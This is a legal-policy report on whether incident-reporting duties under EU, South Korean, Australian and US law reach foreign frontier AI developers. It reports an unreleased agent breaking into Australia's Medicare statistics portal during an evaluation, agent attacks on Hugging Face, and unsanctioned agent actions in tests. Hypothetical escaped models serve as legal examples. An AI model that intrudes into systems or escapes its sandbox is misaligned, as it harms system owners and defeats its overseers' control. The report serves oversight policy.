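A developer may be legally bound to report incidents but struggle to find out about them. A lab can search its records for misuse of a model it runs on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, it cannot see what people do with their copies, and will often learn of an incident from the news, if at all. The Code partly addresses this. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, the Code requires signatories to monitor sources such as media reports and incident databases, and to give users and outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them.

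### A lab that blocks users in the territory

A lab that has never made its model available in the EU has not placed it on the EU market. The Commission's final guidelines make this clearer than the earlier draft did. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), every example in the final version specifies the EU market, while some in the draft did not. A lab that refuses European accounts and payment cards and blocks European internet addresses probably has no duty under Article 55, even if a few people get round the blocks.

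The duty is less certain to reach a developer that supplies a market indirectly. If the Korean lab has clearly excluded the EU market and the Canadian company sells its app there anyway, the Canadian company becomes the provider of the model. The duty to report incidents then falls on the Canadian company, which did not train the model and may not know how it behaves in testing, and not on the lab, which does know.

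How clearly a lab must exclude the EU is unsettled. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that separate Commission guidance, which covers AI systems rather than models, suggests that restrictions in the terms of use may not be enough. Meta's licences for some of its multimodal Llama models withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU, but they hardly excluded the European market, because they allowed Europeans to use products that others had built with those models.

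Slaughter and May also expect the Act's reach to delay or prevent some releases in Europe. Incident reporting alone costs too little to cause this, but the Act also imposes more expensive duties on testing and security. A lab that withdraws from Europe to avoid those duties no longer has to report incidents either. Its agents can still reach European computers over the internet, so the EU can remain exposed to the danger after the reports stop.

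### A model in internal use

Unreleased models are the most important gap in the EU's market-access test. Labs often use a model internally long before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and that later models from OpenAI and Anthropic also appear to have been used internally first. Testing such models can also cause incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a July 2026 account in which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs.

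Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. Much of the dispute concerns *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article. According to Recital 97, model duties apply once the provider places the model on the market. They do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, the recital's next sentence says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

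Supporters of wide coverage can argue that "always" cancels the exception for internal processes, since it comes straight after that exception. A lab's lawyers would reply that no obligation is "relevant" until the model reaches the market. Bird & Bird read the Act as a whole in the narrower way, as applying to a model's provider only once the provider has placed the model on the market.

The Commission takes a middle position. Its guidelines treat using a model in an internal process as placing it on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A lab that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers to ban would probably meet this test. A lab that used the same model only to help its researchers write code could argue that its products would reach customers without it, but this argument would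 be less convincing the more the lab relied on the model.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues for wider coverage. Labs seldom use a model on its own; they build it into a system with tools and permissions. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act treats a model as placed on the market when its provider puts such a system into service. The opposing argument is that Article 2 mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems, not for models. Apollo finds this unpersuasive because the recital expressly covers models inside systems.

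Even if Apollo is right, its argument is of limited use against a foreign lab. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, or for the provider's own use, "in the Union". A lab whose staff use an internal agent only in California has not done that, though it arguably has if its engineers in Dublin use the same agent every day. Coverage could then depend on where the employees with access work, which has little to do with how dangerous the system is.

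Article 2 also contains two exclusions for research. One covers models that a developer has built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model's release, but not "testing in real world conditions". A lab could rely on the second for almost any incident during an evaluation. A regulator might reply that an agent with access to the live internet was operating in real-world conditions. Even if that argument defeated the exclusion, the regulator would still have to show that the lab had placed the model on the market.

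The Code of Practice doesn't settle whether models used only in-house are covered either. Pistillo finds that it refers indirectly to internal use for AI research and lists the ability to automate such research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must also submit a safety report before they place a model on the EU market. Freshfields add that the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its first large training run. These rules make developers consider risks early, but they are mostly written for developers that will eventually release the model. METR similarly describes the Act as binding companies whose models are, or will be, deployed in the EU. Even that reading would leave out a lab that plans to keep its best model in-house permanently.

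OpenAI's report to EU authorities about Hugging Face therefore proves little about whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Europeans could already use that model, OpenAI had placed it on the market and could not rely on this gap. An attack by the unreleased model alone would have raised the question directly.

### Applying the law where harm occurs

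An effects hook would require developers to report to a country when their models seriously harm someone there, which avoids arguments about release dates and login accounts. Competition authorities have long used effects hooks to fine foreign companies for price-fixing agreements made abroad that raised prices at home. Many countries' computer crime laws similarly apply to hackers overseas who damage computers in the country.

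The EU already has a similar rule for AI systems. Article 2 of the AI Act covers foreign providers if their system's output "is used in the Union". Slaughter and May explain that legislators added this partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the result. Read literally, it could cover an American provider because somebody shared one AI-generated picture on European social media. The Commission has said in its transparency guidelines that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough by itself, but it has not said what a provider must do to show that a use was one of these.

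This clause does not close the gap for unreleased models. It covers providers of AI systems, whereas Article 55's reporting duty applies to providers of models. Article 73 of the Act has a separate reporting duty for systems, but it concerns high-risk ones, such as software for sorting job applicants. If an internal agent in California shut down a hospital in Lyon, the clause would not clearly require its developer to report under either article.

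South Korea's AI Basic Act is broader because Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users. It could cover a foreign developer that has no office in South Korea, and perhaps one that sells nothing there. The wording is still narrower than a test based on local harm. If a foreign lab's AI agent broke into a Korean ministry's computer systems, the ministry would be a victim but not a user of the model, and the effect on the market might be negligible. A Korean regulator would have to stretch "market or users" to cover the break-in.

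The act also does not require incident reports. Developers of the largest models must set up a risk management system, which includes monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry therefore learns how a company prepares for incidents, but the company does not have to notify it when one happens. Schwab and colleagues checked the act and its enforcement decree and found no channel for reporting serious incidents.

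Financial regulators in South Korea have issued voluntary guidelines that ask financial companies to immediately report AI incidents that could escalate into a systemic risk. The guidelines do not apply to the model's developer. In mid-2026, the government was also consulting on a notification for operators of models above the act's compute threshold, which Schwab and colleagues think may close part of the gap. For now, South Korea's rules have a wide territorial reach but include no incident reporting duty.

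### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how much it can matter whether a reporting duty reaches foreign developers through market access or local harm. While evaluating an unreleased model in June 2026, OpenAI asked one of its agents to research medical spending. According to documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June Australian time.

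OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

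OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past runs begun after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. The agency that runs Medicare did not notice the email for about 36 hours. It took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

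The government had therefore waited 83 days for the first notice. OpenAI may not have found the breach for the first 54 of those days, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have helped during that time. A law requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have set a deadline of 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. California's 15-day limit would have set it at 27 August. Both deadlines would have applied only if the breach counted as a reportable incident, and under California's definition it probably would not, because nobody was hurt.

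Australia had no such law. Its only guidance on developers reporting serious AI incidents was not binding, according to Schwab and colleagues. If Australia had copied the EU's market test, OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not apply. Australians use ChatGPT, but the test is whether the provider has placed that particular model on the market, and the model that broke into the portal was unreleased. OpenAI was also testing the model, not using it in a process essential to a product for Australians.

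A law covering all models of any developer that sold at least one in Australia would have worked better, because it would have required OpenAI to report on the unreleased model as well. California similarly requires frontier developers to report incidents with any of their frontier models, including unreleased ones.

An effects hook would also have applied, even to a lab with no Australian customers, because the intrusion happened on an Australian government system. South Korea's wording might not have covered the intrusion, since Medicare was not OpenAI's customer in this incident, but a clause on "unauthorised access to a computer system in Australia" would have covered it.

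The case also shows why the duty has to bind the developer. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A law requiring victims to report hacks cannot help when the victim has not noticed the hack. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, but now thought it better to notify with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

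The government was considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome it. Voluntary reporting had improved quickly, but only at one company and only after a scandal. With a duty, there would also be a named office to receive reports, so that an urgent notice would not end up in an inbox for public tips.

### Reporting duties in other countries

The survey by Schwab and colleagues covers Australia, the EU and eighteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. None of them hosted a developer known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are both estimated to have used less compute than that. Any duty these governments place on the developers of the largest models therefore has to apply to companies based abroad.

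Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own for serious AI incidents. EU duties apply directly in two of them, France and Germany. The other eight, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no such duty at all. The researchers found 27 provisions elsewhere that imposed or recommended some form of reporting, but most applied to someone other than the developer, such as a bank, a government department or an online platform. Only nine applied to providers, and three of those, all in EU law, were binding and in force.

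The survey leaves out defence and national security, where rules are often secret. It counts only incidents with serious harm, so it would miss a duty limited to near misses. It also excludes the United States and China. China does impose reporting duties, and the Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the companies covered. China's 2023 rules require providers of generative AI services to deal with unlawful content and report it to the authorities. They were not written for escaped agents, so they are a poor substitute for an incident reporting duty elsewhere.

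Some governments may hope to benefit from the EU's law instead. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings for Schwab and colleagues attributed the lack of Swiss rules to reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. That could work for safety testing, because a model made safer for users in the EU is usually safer for Swiss users too. It works less well for incident reports, which go to the AI Office in Brussels and reach the Swiss government only if the EU passes them on.

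### Using both hooks

Market access is easier to prove and plan for than local harm. A developer knows where it sells, so it can learn the rules and set up a reporting process before anything goes wrong, and the authority knows which companies to watch. If the duty depends on local harm, neither may know that it applies until after the harm. A lab with no Australian customers is unlikely to have read Australian law, and it may not know where a hacked server is. The Medicare portal was recognisably a government website, but a company's files might be stored in a data centre several countries away from the company.

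A rule that covers foreign developers only when they cause local harm misses incidents that have not yet hurt anyone. If thieves copy a model's parameters from a lab in Singapore, the immediate loss is in Singapore, although the thieves could use the model against any country. If an agent escapes its sandbox and an engineer stops it an hour later, no country can point to local harm. The American laws and bills make some such events reportable because they are warning signs of worse ones.

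The table applies the hooks to five incidents at a foreign lab, assuming the model is large enough and the event is reportable.

| Incident | Market hook on the model, as in the EU | Market hook on the company | Effects hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model sold locally breaks into a local hospital's computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unreleased model does so; the lab sells other models locally | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
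| An unreleased model does so; the lab sells nothing locally | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model sold locally; no harm yet | Yes | Yes | No |
| An unreleased model escapes and harms nobody; the lab sells other models locally | Disputed | Yes | No |

A country without its own frontier developers should probably cover any lab that meets either the company-wide market hook or the effects hook. The market hook would cover theft and escapes at every lab that does business in the country, including those involving unreleased models. The effects hook would add labs that sell nothing in the country but whose models cause harm there. Together, the two hooks cover all five incidents in the table. They would still miss an escape with no local victims at a lab with no local sales, but that is mainly a matter for the lab's home country.

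A reporting duty triggered by local harm needs limits, because one faulty test can affect many countries. Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. If those organisations were in 30 countries, each with its own form, deadline and definition, OpenAI's staff might spend the first days after an attack on paperwork. Governments could reduce that paperwork by accepting a common form. They could also limit the trigger to deaths, serious injuries and intrusions into computer systems, and start the deadline only when the developer has good reason to believe both that its model was responsible and that the harm occurred in the country.

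## Reaching foreign developers under United States law

Whether an American reporting duty covers foreign developers such as Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba depends first on how the statute words the required connection to the jurisdiction. The main American texts word this requirement differently or omit it.

### The wording of each link

The FRONTIER Act, which is still a House bill, would require two links to American commerce. A frontier developer must be an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and its model must be "made available or used" in that commerce. In American constitutional law, interstate commerce crosses state lines and foreign commerce runs between the United States and another country. A sale from Paris to Chicago is therefore foreign commerce, but a sale from Paris to Lyon is neither.

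The bill's required link between a model and American commerce leaves a gap. Suppose a Paris lab sells one frontier model to Americans and is testing a stronger one that only its staff in France use. The first model makes the lab a frontier developer. But nobody has made the second available or used it in American commerce, so it is not a frontier model under the bill's definitions, and the lab would not have to report the second model's escape. An American lab would probably have to report the same event, since its staff and servers are usually spread over several states and the bill's reporting form includes questions about internal use. If the French model broke into an American company's computers, the government could argue that it had been "used" in foreign commerce. But the bill uses the phrase "in commerce", which courts read more narrowly than "affecting commerce", as the Supreme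 Court explained in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001).

The bill also treats foreign labs more lightly when it sorts developers into tiers. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts AI spending only if a developer paid or incurred it "in interstate or foreign commerce". Suppose that over three years the Paris lab spends $900 million on French staff, buildings and electricity and $600 million on American chips and cloud services. Only the $600 million clearly counts, so the lab stays below the $1 billion threshold for an annual audit. An American lab with the same $1.5 billion budget would exceed it. Incident reporting has no spending test, so this does not affect who must report.

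New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state. The National Law Review notes that an out-of-state headquarters does not by itself exclude a company. A model with New York customers is deployed there, and a model that an engineer helps to train from Brooklyn is arguably developed there in part. If an escaped model copied itself onto a server in Manhattan, it would be operating partly in New York even if its developer had never released it. It is less clear whether a model would be operating in New York if it stayed on a server in Paris and only sent commands to a computer in Manhattan.

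The reporting section of California's SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, has no such clause, and the law defines a frontier developer by compute alone. Read literally, it covers any foreign lab that meets the compute threshold, even one that has never dealt with anyone in California.

A court would almost certainly not read it that way, because California's courts presume that the legislature did not mean to regulate events outside the state. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the state's overtime rules to visiting employees for work they did in California, but refused to apply its unfair competition law to work they did elsewhere. A court would have to decide for itself what link to California SB 53 requires, and could reasonably pick sales to Californians, training in California or harm there. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies the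 law should cover among the design choices that California makes early in implementation. Adding a sentence like New York's would settle the territorial part of that choice.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks the definitions and structure of the other two state laws, but those two differ on territorial reach. In the version that the Illinois General Assembly published before enactment, the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, with no geographic limit. A foreign lab would need to check the signed act for a separate clause on territory before assuming that it is covered or exempt. Without such a clause, Illinois's presumption against applying its statutes outside the state would become relevant. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois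 Supreme Court limited the state's consumer fraud law to transactions that took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois.

### The "US person" rule

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule whose coverage depended on nationality and presence in the United States rather than on commerce. It would have required a "covered U.S. person" to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or of plans for one within six months. The term included American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law along with their foreign branches, and individuals in the United States. According to Durán's *US targets AI risks with mandatory reporting*, the department had already run a pilot survey and also wanted information on cybersecurity and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

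The department had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, on which it rested, and it never took effect.

A nationality test is easy to apply, since a company knows where it is incorporated. It also covers an American lab that trains its model in a data centre abroad, and courts have long accepted that Congress may regulate Americans outside the country. But it leaves out foreign labs. A French company with ten million American users would not have been a US person. Its American subsidiary, if it had one, would have been, but would have had nothing to report unless it conducted the training run itself.

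The rule might also have encouraged American companies to move runs to foreign subsidiaries. It covered an American company's foreign branch, which is legally part of the company, but not a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate company under foreign law. An American group could have argued that the rule didn't cover a run that its Irish subsidiary conducted entirely with staff and computers in Ireland. An incident reporting duty could use nationality to cover American labs wherever they work, but it would need another legal basis to cover other developers.

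### Three labs and three legal questions

Even with a well-worded link, the government could still lose a case. A court has to consider whether the statute applies to events abroad and whether the court has power over the company. If a state brings the case, the court may also have to decide whether the US Constitution lets the state regulate conduct elsewhere. These questions are easy to confuse because they all depend partly on the company's contacts with the territory, but they have different remedies. A legislature can amend a statute that does not clearly apply abroad, but a state legislature cannot remove a constitutional limit on its own power.

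Take three invented labs, each of which has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and lost control of it.

- The French lab sells access to customers across the United States and runs a sales office in New York. Its model escapes during a test in Paris.
- The Chinese lab sells nothing in the United States and has no office there. It posts its model's weights on an American-run repository, and Americans download them. An agent built on the model escapes from the lab's own offices in Shanghai.
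- The Norwegian lab blocks American users but trains its model on servers that it rents in Virginia. The model escapes from those servers during training.

### Whether the statute applies abroad

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court first looks for a clear, affirmative indication that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct the statute regulates or the interests it protects, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus happened in the United States. The Court held that RICO, a law against organised crime, covers some foreign crimes because it incorporates offences that clearly apply abroad, but that private parties suing for damages must show an injury inside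 the United States.

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on conduct abroad. Its reference to "foreign commerce" is probably not enough to make it apply there, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that general references to foreign commerce are insufficient. The government would therefore have to show that the case was domestic.

Reaching foreign developers under United States law became harder after *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023). German and Austrian companies had sold radio controls for heavy machinery, mostly in Europe, under an American company's trademarks, and a jury had awarded the American company about $96 million. The Supreme Court held that the trademark provisions cover only infringing use in commerce within the United States. Harm in the United States is not enough if the relevant conduct took place elsewhere. An incident reporting statute that is silent about conduct abroad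 would therefore not automatically cover a foreign lab just because the victim is American.

It is hard to say what the relevant conduct is when a lab fails to report. The government could argue that it is the failure itself, which happens in Washington because the report was due there. *United States v. Lombardo* (1916), a case about where to hold criminal trials, gives this some support. The Supreme Court held that a person who failed to file a statement with a federal official had committed the offence at the official's office in Washington. A foreign lab would answer that the act's real focus is how developers handle dangerous models. If a missing form were enough, Congress could regulate anyone in the world by requiring them to send paperwork to Washington, and the presumption against extraterritoriality would mean very little.

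The government's argument looks strongest against the Norwegian lab, because the escape happened in Virginia. That lab could better defend itself by arguing from the bill's wording that nobody had yet "used" an unfinished model in commerce. The French lab is probably covered too. Its model escaped in Paris, but the lab supplies the same model to Americans, so a report about it concerns a product on the American market. The Chinese lab has the best chance of avoiding the statute. It uploaded the weights to an American service, which is some conduct in the United States, but other people downloaded them.

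Congress could remove most of this doubt with one sentence stating that the reporting duty applies to foreign developers. After the Supreme Court limited securities fraud law to domestic transactions in 2010, Congress quickly amended the law to let the government bring cases over foreign conduct with a foreseeable substantial effect in the United States. But it worded the change as a rule about which cases courts could hear rather than what the law prohibited, and lawyers spent years arguing over whether it had worked. An AI bill should therefore put the sentence in the provision that creates the reporting duty.

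### Whether a court can hear the case

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. A company can face any kind of claim where it is "at home", which normally means where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Elsewhere, the claim usually has to arise from or relate to the company's deliberate contacts with that place. None of the three labs is at home in the United States.

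A company can also consent to being sued in a state's courts. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could treat a railway's registration to do business there as consent to be sued on any claim, including one by a former employee who blamed his illness on work in Ohio and Virginia. Registration has this effect only where state law provides for it. New York's highest court ruled in 2021 that the state's existing law does not, so the French lab's New York office would not expose it to every kind of claim. The legislature could add a consent provision to the RAISE Act, but Justice Alito, whose vote was needed for the majority in *Mallory*, warned that such a rule might violate the constitutional limits on state power over commerce.

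The French lab's sales to Californians are enough for the state to sue it there anyway. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian shopper claimed that a Canadian payments company had put tracking software on his phone and collected his data. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Shopify could be sued in California even though it treated Californians like customers everywhere else. A lab that runs a chatbot for Californian customers has a similar relationship with them. The state would still have to show that the missing report relates to the lab's dealings with those customers, which is straightforward if the escaped model is the one the lab sells and harder if it is an unreleased one.

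*Briskin* helps much less against the Chinese lab. Shopify's software ran on the shopper's phone and could detect his location, but a lab that posts weights on somebody else's website has no further contact with the people who download them and may not know which state they live in. The decision also binds only federal courts in the western states, not those in New York or Illinois.

The federal government has an advantage over the states in reaching foreign companies. If a company is not subject to the courts of any one state and the claim arises under federal law, a federal procedural rule lets a federal court count the company's contacts with the whole country. For example, if 40,000 Americans across 50 states have downloaded the Chinese lab's model, the average of 800 per state might be too few to give any state court jurisdiction. A federal court could consider all 40,000, as well as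 the lab's decision to use an American repository.

The Supreme Court widened that advantage in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025). It upheld a statute that let American victims of terrorism sue the organisation in federal court, and held that the Fifth Amendment limits federal courts less tightly than the Fourteenth Amendment limits state courts. Congress had written that statute for a narrow group of defendants and tied it to national security and foreign policy, and the Court did not decide how far Congress could go in other cases. The FRONTIER Act has no similar clause for foreign frontier developers, but one would have a respectable chance of being upheld, since there are few such developers and the risk is plainly national.

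The Norwegian lab rented servers in Virginia and lost control of its model there, so a federal court in Virginia could hear a federal case about the missing report. The government would not need to rely on *Fuld* or add up the lab's contacts across the country. A New York or California court could not hear the case, because the lab has done nothing in either state.

### Whether a state may regulate conduct elsewhere

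The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with such commerce. Companies used to argue that a state law was invalid if in practice it controlled business outside the state. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected that as a general rule. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The Court upheld the ban, mainly because it treated Californian and outside producers alike.

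The state incident reporting duties seem safer from legal challenge than the pork rule. They treat local and foreign developers alike, and a short report costs far less than rebuilding barns. New York can therefore probably require the French lab to report the model's escape, even though it happened in Paris.

But California's pork rule applied only to meat sold in California. The Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate outside transactions by people with no connection to the state. Read literally, SB 53 would come close to regulating the Norwegian lab in that way, which gives a court another reason to read the law as requiring a link to California. The Chinese lab falls in between. New York could point to copies of the model running on computers in the state, while the lab could reply that it has no business there and no control over the copies.

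States also have to avoid interfering with foreign policy. To help Holocaust survivors and their heirs, a 1999 California law required insurers doing business in the state to disclose details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck the law down because it conflicted with the president's approach to settling those claims with European governments. A Chinese lab could cite the case against a state that demanded incident reports, since the California law also required information about events abroad. The lab's argument would be strongest if the demand conflicted with an arrangement between the US and Chinese governments on AI incidents.

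The table gives the likely results for the escaped models, taking the FRONTIER Act as introduced and ignoring preemption.

| | French lab | Chinese lab | Norwegian lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the FRONTIER Act apply? | Probably | Uncertain | Probably, if training counts as use in commerce |
| Can a federal court hear the case? | Yes | Probably | Yes, in Virginia |
| Does the RAISE Act apply? | Yes | Yes, on its literal wording | No |
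| Can a New York court hear the case? | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| May New York impose the duty? | Yes | Probably | Not on this lab |
| Does SB 53 apply? | Probably | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Can a California court hear the case? | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| May California impose the duty? | Yes | Uncertain | Not on this lab |

If the Norwegian lab's rented servers were in Buffalo instead of Virginia, all three of its answers for New York would change. The lab would then be developing its model partly in New York, and the escape would have happened there.

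### What the federal bill would displace

When Congress preempts state law, it can remove a state duty on foreign labs without putting a federal duty in its place.

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state laws in court. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft as it stood, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

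The sponsors then narrowed the clause. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan presents the July version as a response to criticism of the draft from Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that now supports the bill. The FRONTIER Act would displace state duties on AI developers only in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In those fields, however, the displacement would last longer than under the draft because it has no expiry date.

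The July text may not displace state laws that have already passed. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, but a state could argue that obligations already in force when Congress acts are not new. A judge might well accept the summary as evidence of the sponsors' aim, though judges who follow the literal wording would give it little weight.

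The clause also protects far more developers than the bill regulates. It defines an AI developer as any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, with no compute threshold and no requirement that it operate in American commerce. Suppose a court decides that the FRONTIER Act does not cover the Chinese lab's escape because it happened in Shanghai. The RAISE Act's wording covers the lab, but if the clause displaced that act's reporting duty, New York could no longer enforce it, and the lab would not owe a report to anyone in the United States. Passing the bill could therefore reduce the coverage of foreign labs.

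States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, and they could regulate businesses that use AI, as long as they put no duties on the developer. New York could probably require a hospital to report an accident involving the Chinese lab's model, but the hospital would not know about the escape in Shanghai.

### A federal floor

The floor in Trahan's November outline would preempt only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. This would close the gap for foreign labs, because any state duty protects people more than no duty. The floor is harder to apply where federal and state laws both cover the same lab.

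| State duty | July text | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's reports within 15 days | Displaced, unless "new" protects existing laws | Probably gives way to the federal 72 hours |
| RAISE Act's reports within 72 hours | Displaced, unless "new" protects existing laws | Unclear, since the deadlines match |
| A future duty on developers of models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations | Displaced | Survives |
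| A future duty on foreign labs that the federal act does not cover | Displaced | Survives |
| A duty on hospitals to report accidents with AI they use | Survives | Presumably survives |

The answer for SB 53 depends on whether the comparison is between whole laws or individual requirements. Its deadline is weaker than the bill's, but another part of the law might be stronger, and the outline has no published text that explains which comparison to use. Comparing individual requirements would be safer for keeping foreign labs covered. If whole laws were compared, a court might strike down an entire state law because of a slow deadline, including the part that covered labs outside the federal act.

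Utah's HB 286 shows how this could affect new laws. Doug Fiefia's bill would have required developers above 10²⁶ operations to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Broadband Breakfast profile of Fiefia reports that the White House said it was "categorically opposed" in February 2026, and the bill died in the state senate. Keith reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. Under the July text, Utah could not enforce the bill's reporting requirement against anyone. Under a federal floor, Utah could enforce the requirement against developers outside the federal duty, but Fiefia would probably have to shorten the deadline for developers the federal duty covers.

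Industry groups want a single standard because they fear a different set of rules in each state. California and Illinois already have a way to reduce that problem for incident reporting. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated rule then meets California's reporting requirement by following it, even if the federal rule requires no report to the state. If that developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. Illinois has a similar system, but Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois must designate equivalent or stricter federal rules, while California can choose whether to do so.

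California's SB 53 lets a developer comply by "meeting the standards stated by" the federal rule, so a foreign lab, such as a French one, could apparently use this option even if it was unsure whether the federal rule legally applied to it. A single report to the federal government would then satisfy both that government and California. Congress could give companies much of the uniformity they want by requiring every state to accept the federal report, while leaving the state duties in place.

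### Lawsuits so far

No lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 was publicly known at the start of December 2026. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law about discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. Colorado replaced that law in May before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the suits set no precedent on the limits of state power.

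More cases may follow. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. The group is right at least about the order, which tells government lawyers to sue but does not itself cancel any state law. The lawyers still have to show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and *Ross* has made the most obvious constitutional argument harder to win.

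The leading American labs seem unlikely to bring the first case. Rebecca Kern, a journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), said that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois. A foreign lab that New York tried to fine would have better arguments and less reason to stay on good terms with the state.

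### Congress or the states

Congress has more secure legal authority over foreign labs than a state does. It has express power over foreign commerce and, unlike a state, need not avoid interfering with national foreign policy. Federal courts can count a lab's contacts with the whole country, and *Fuld* suggests that Congress may extend their jurisdiction further. The federal government can also put pressure on foreign labs in a way that states cannot, by controlling exports of the chips that many of them want. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips through rented data centres abroad.

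The FRONTIER Act uses little of this power. New York's single sentence on whether the duty applies to a foreign lab is clearer than the federal bill, because it names the activities that count and requires only one of them. Congress could do the same nationally by applying the duty to any developer, wherever it is based, that offers any model to people in the United States or trains or runs a frontier model on computers there. The duty could also apply to any frontier developer whose model causes serious harm in the country. It should cover all of these developers' frontier models, including, for example, an unreleased model in Paris. A separate clause could give federal courts jurisdiction over these developers in reporting cases.

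Courts might still refuse to apply the broadest part of such a law to a lab with almost no American contacts. Congress should therefore not override a company's state reporting duty merely because the company builds AI. If Congress wants to override state incident reporting at all, it could do so only for developers that owe a federal report. New York could then still require a report from any lab that the federal duty turns out not to cover.

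## Registration, local agents and reports from other parties

Even when a reporting duty covers a foreign lab and a court can hear the case, officials need somebody to call and somewhere to deliver legal papers. Delivering a lawsuit abroad usually means going through the other country's authorities under the Hague Service Convention, and that can take months. A local agent avoids that delay, because the Supreme Court held in *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988) that the convention does not apply when the papers validly reach a foreign company's agent inside the United States.

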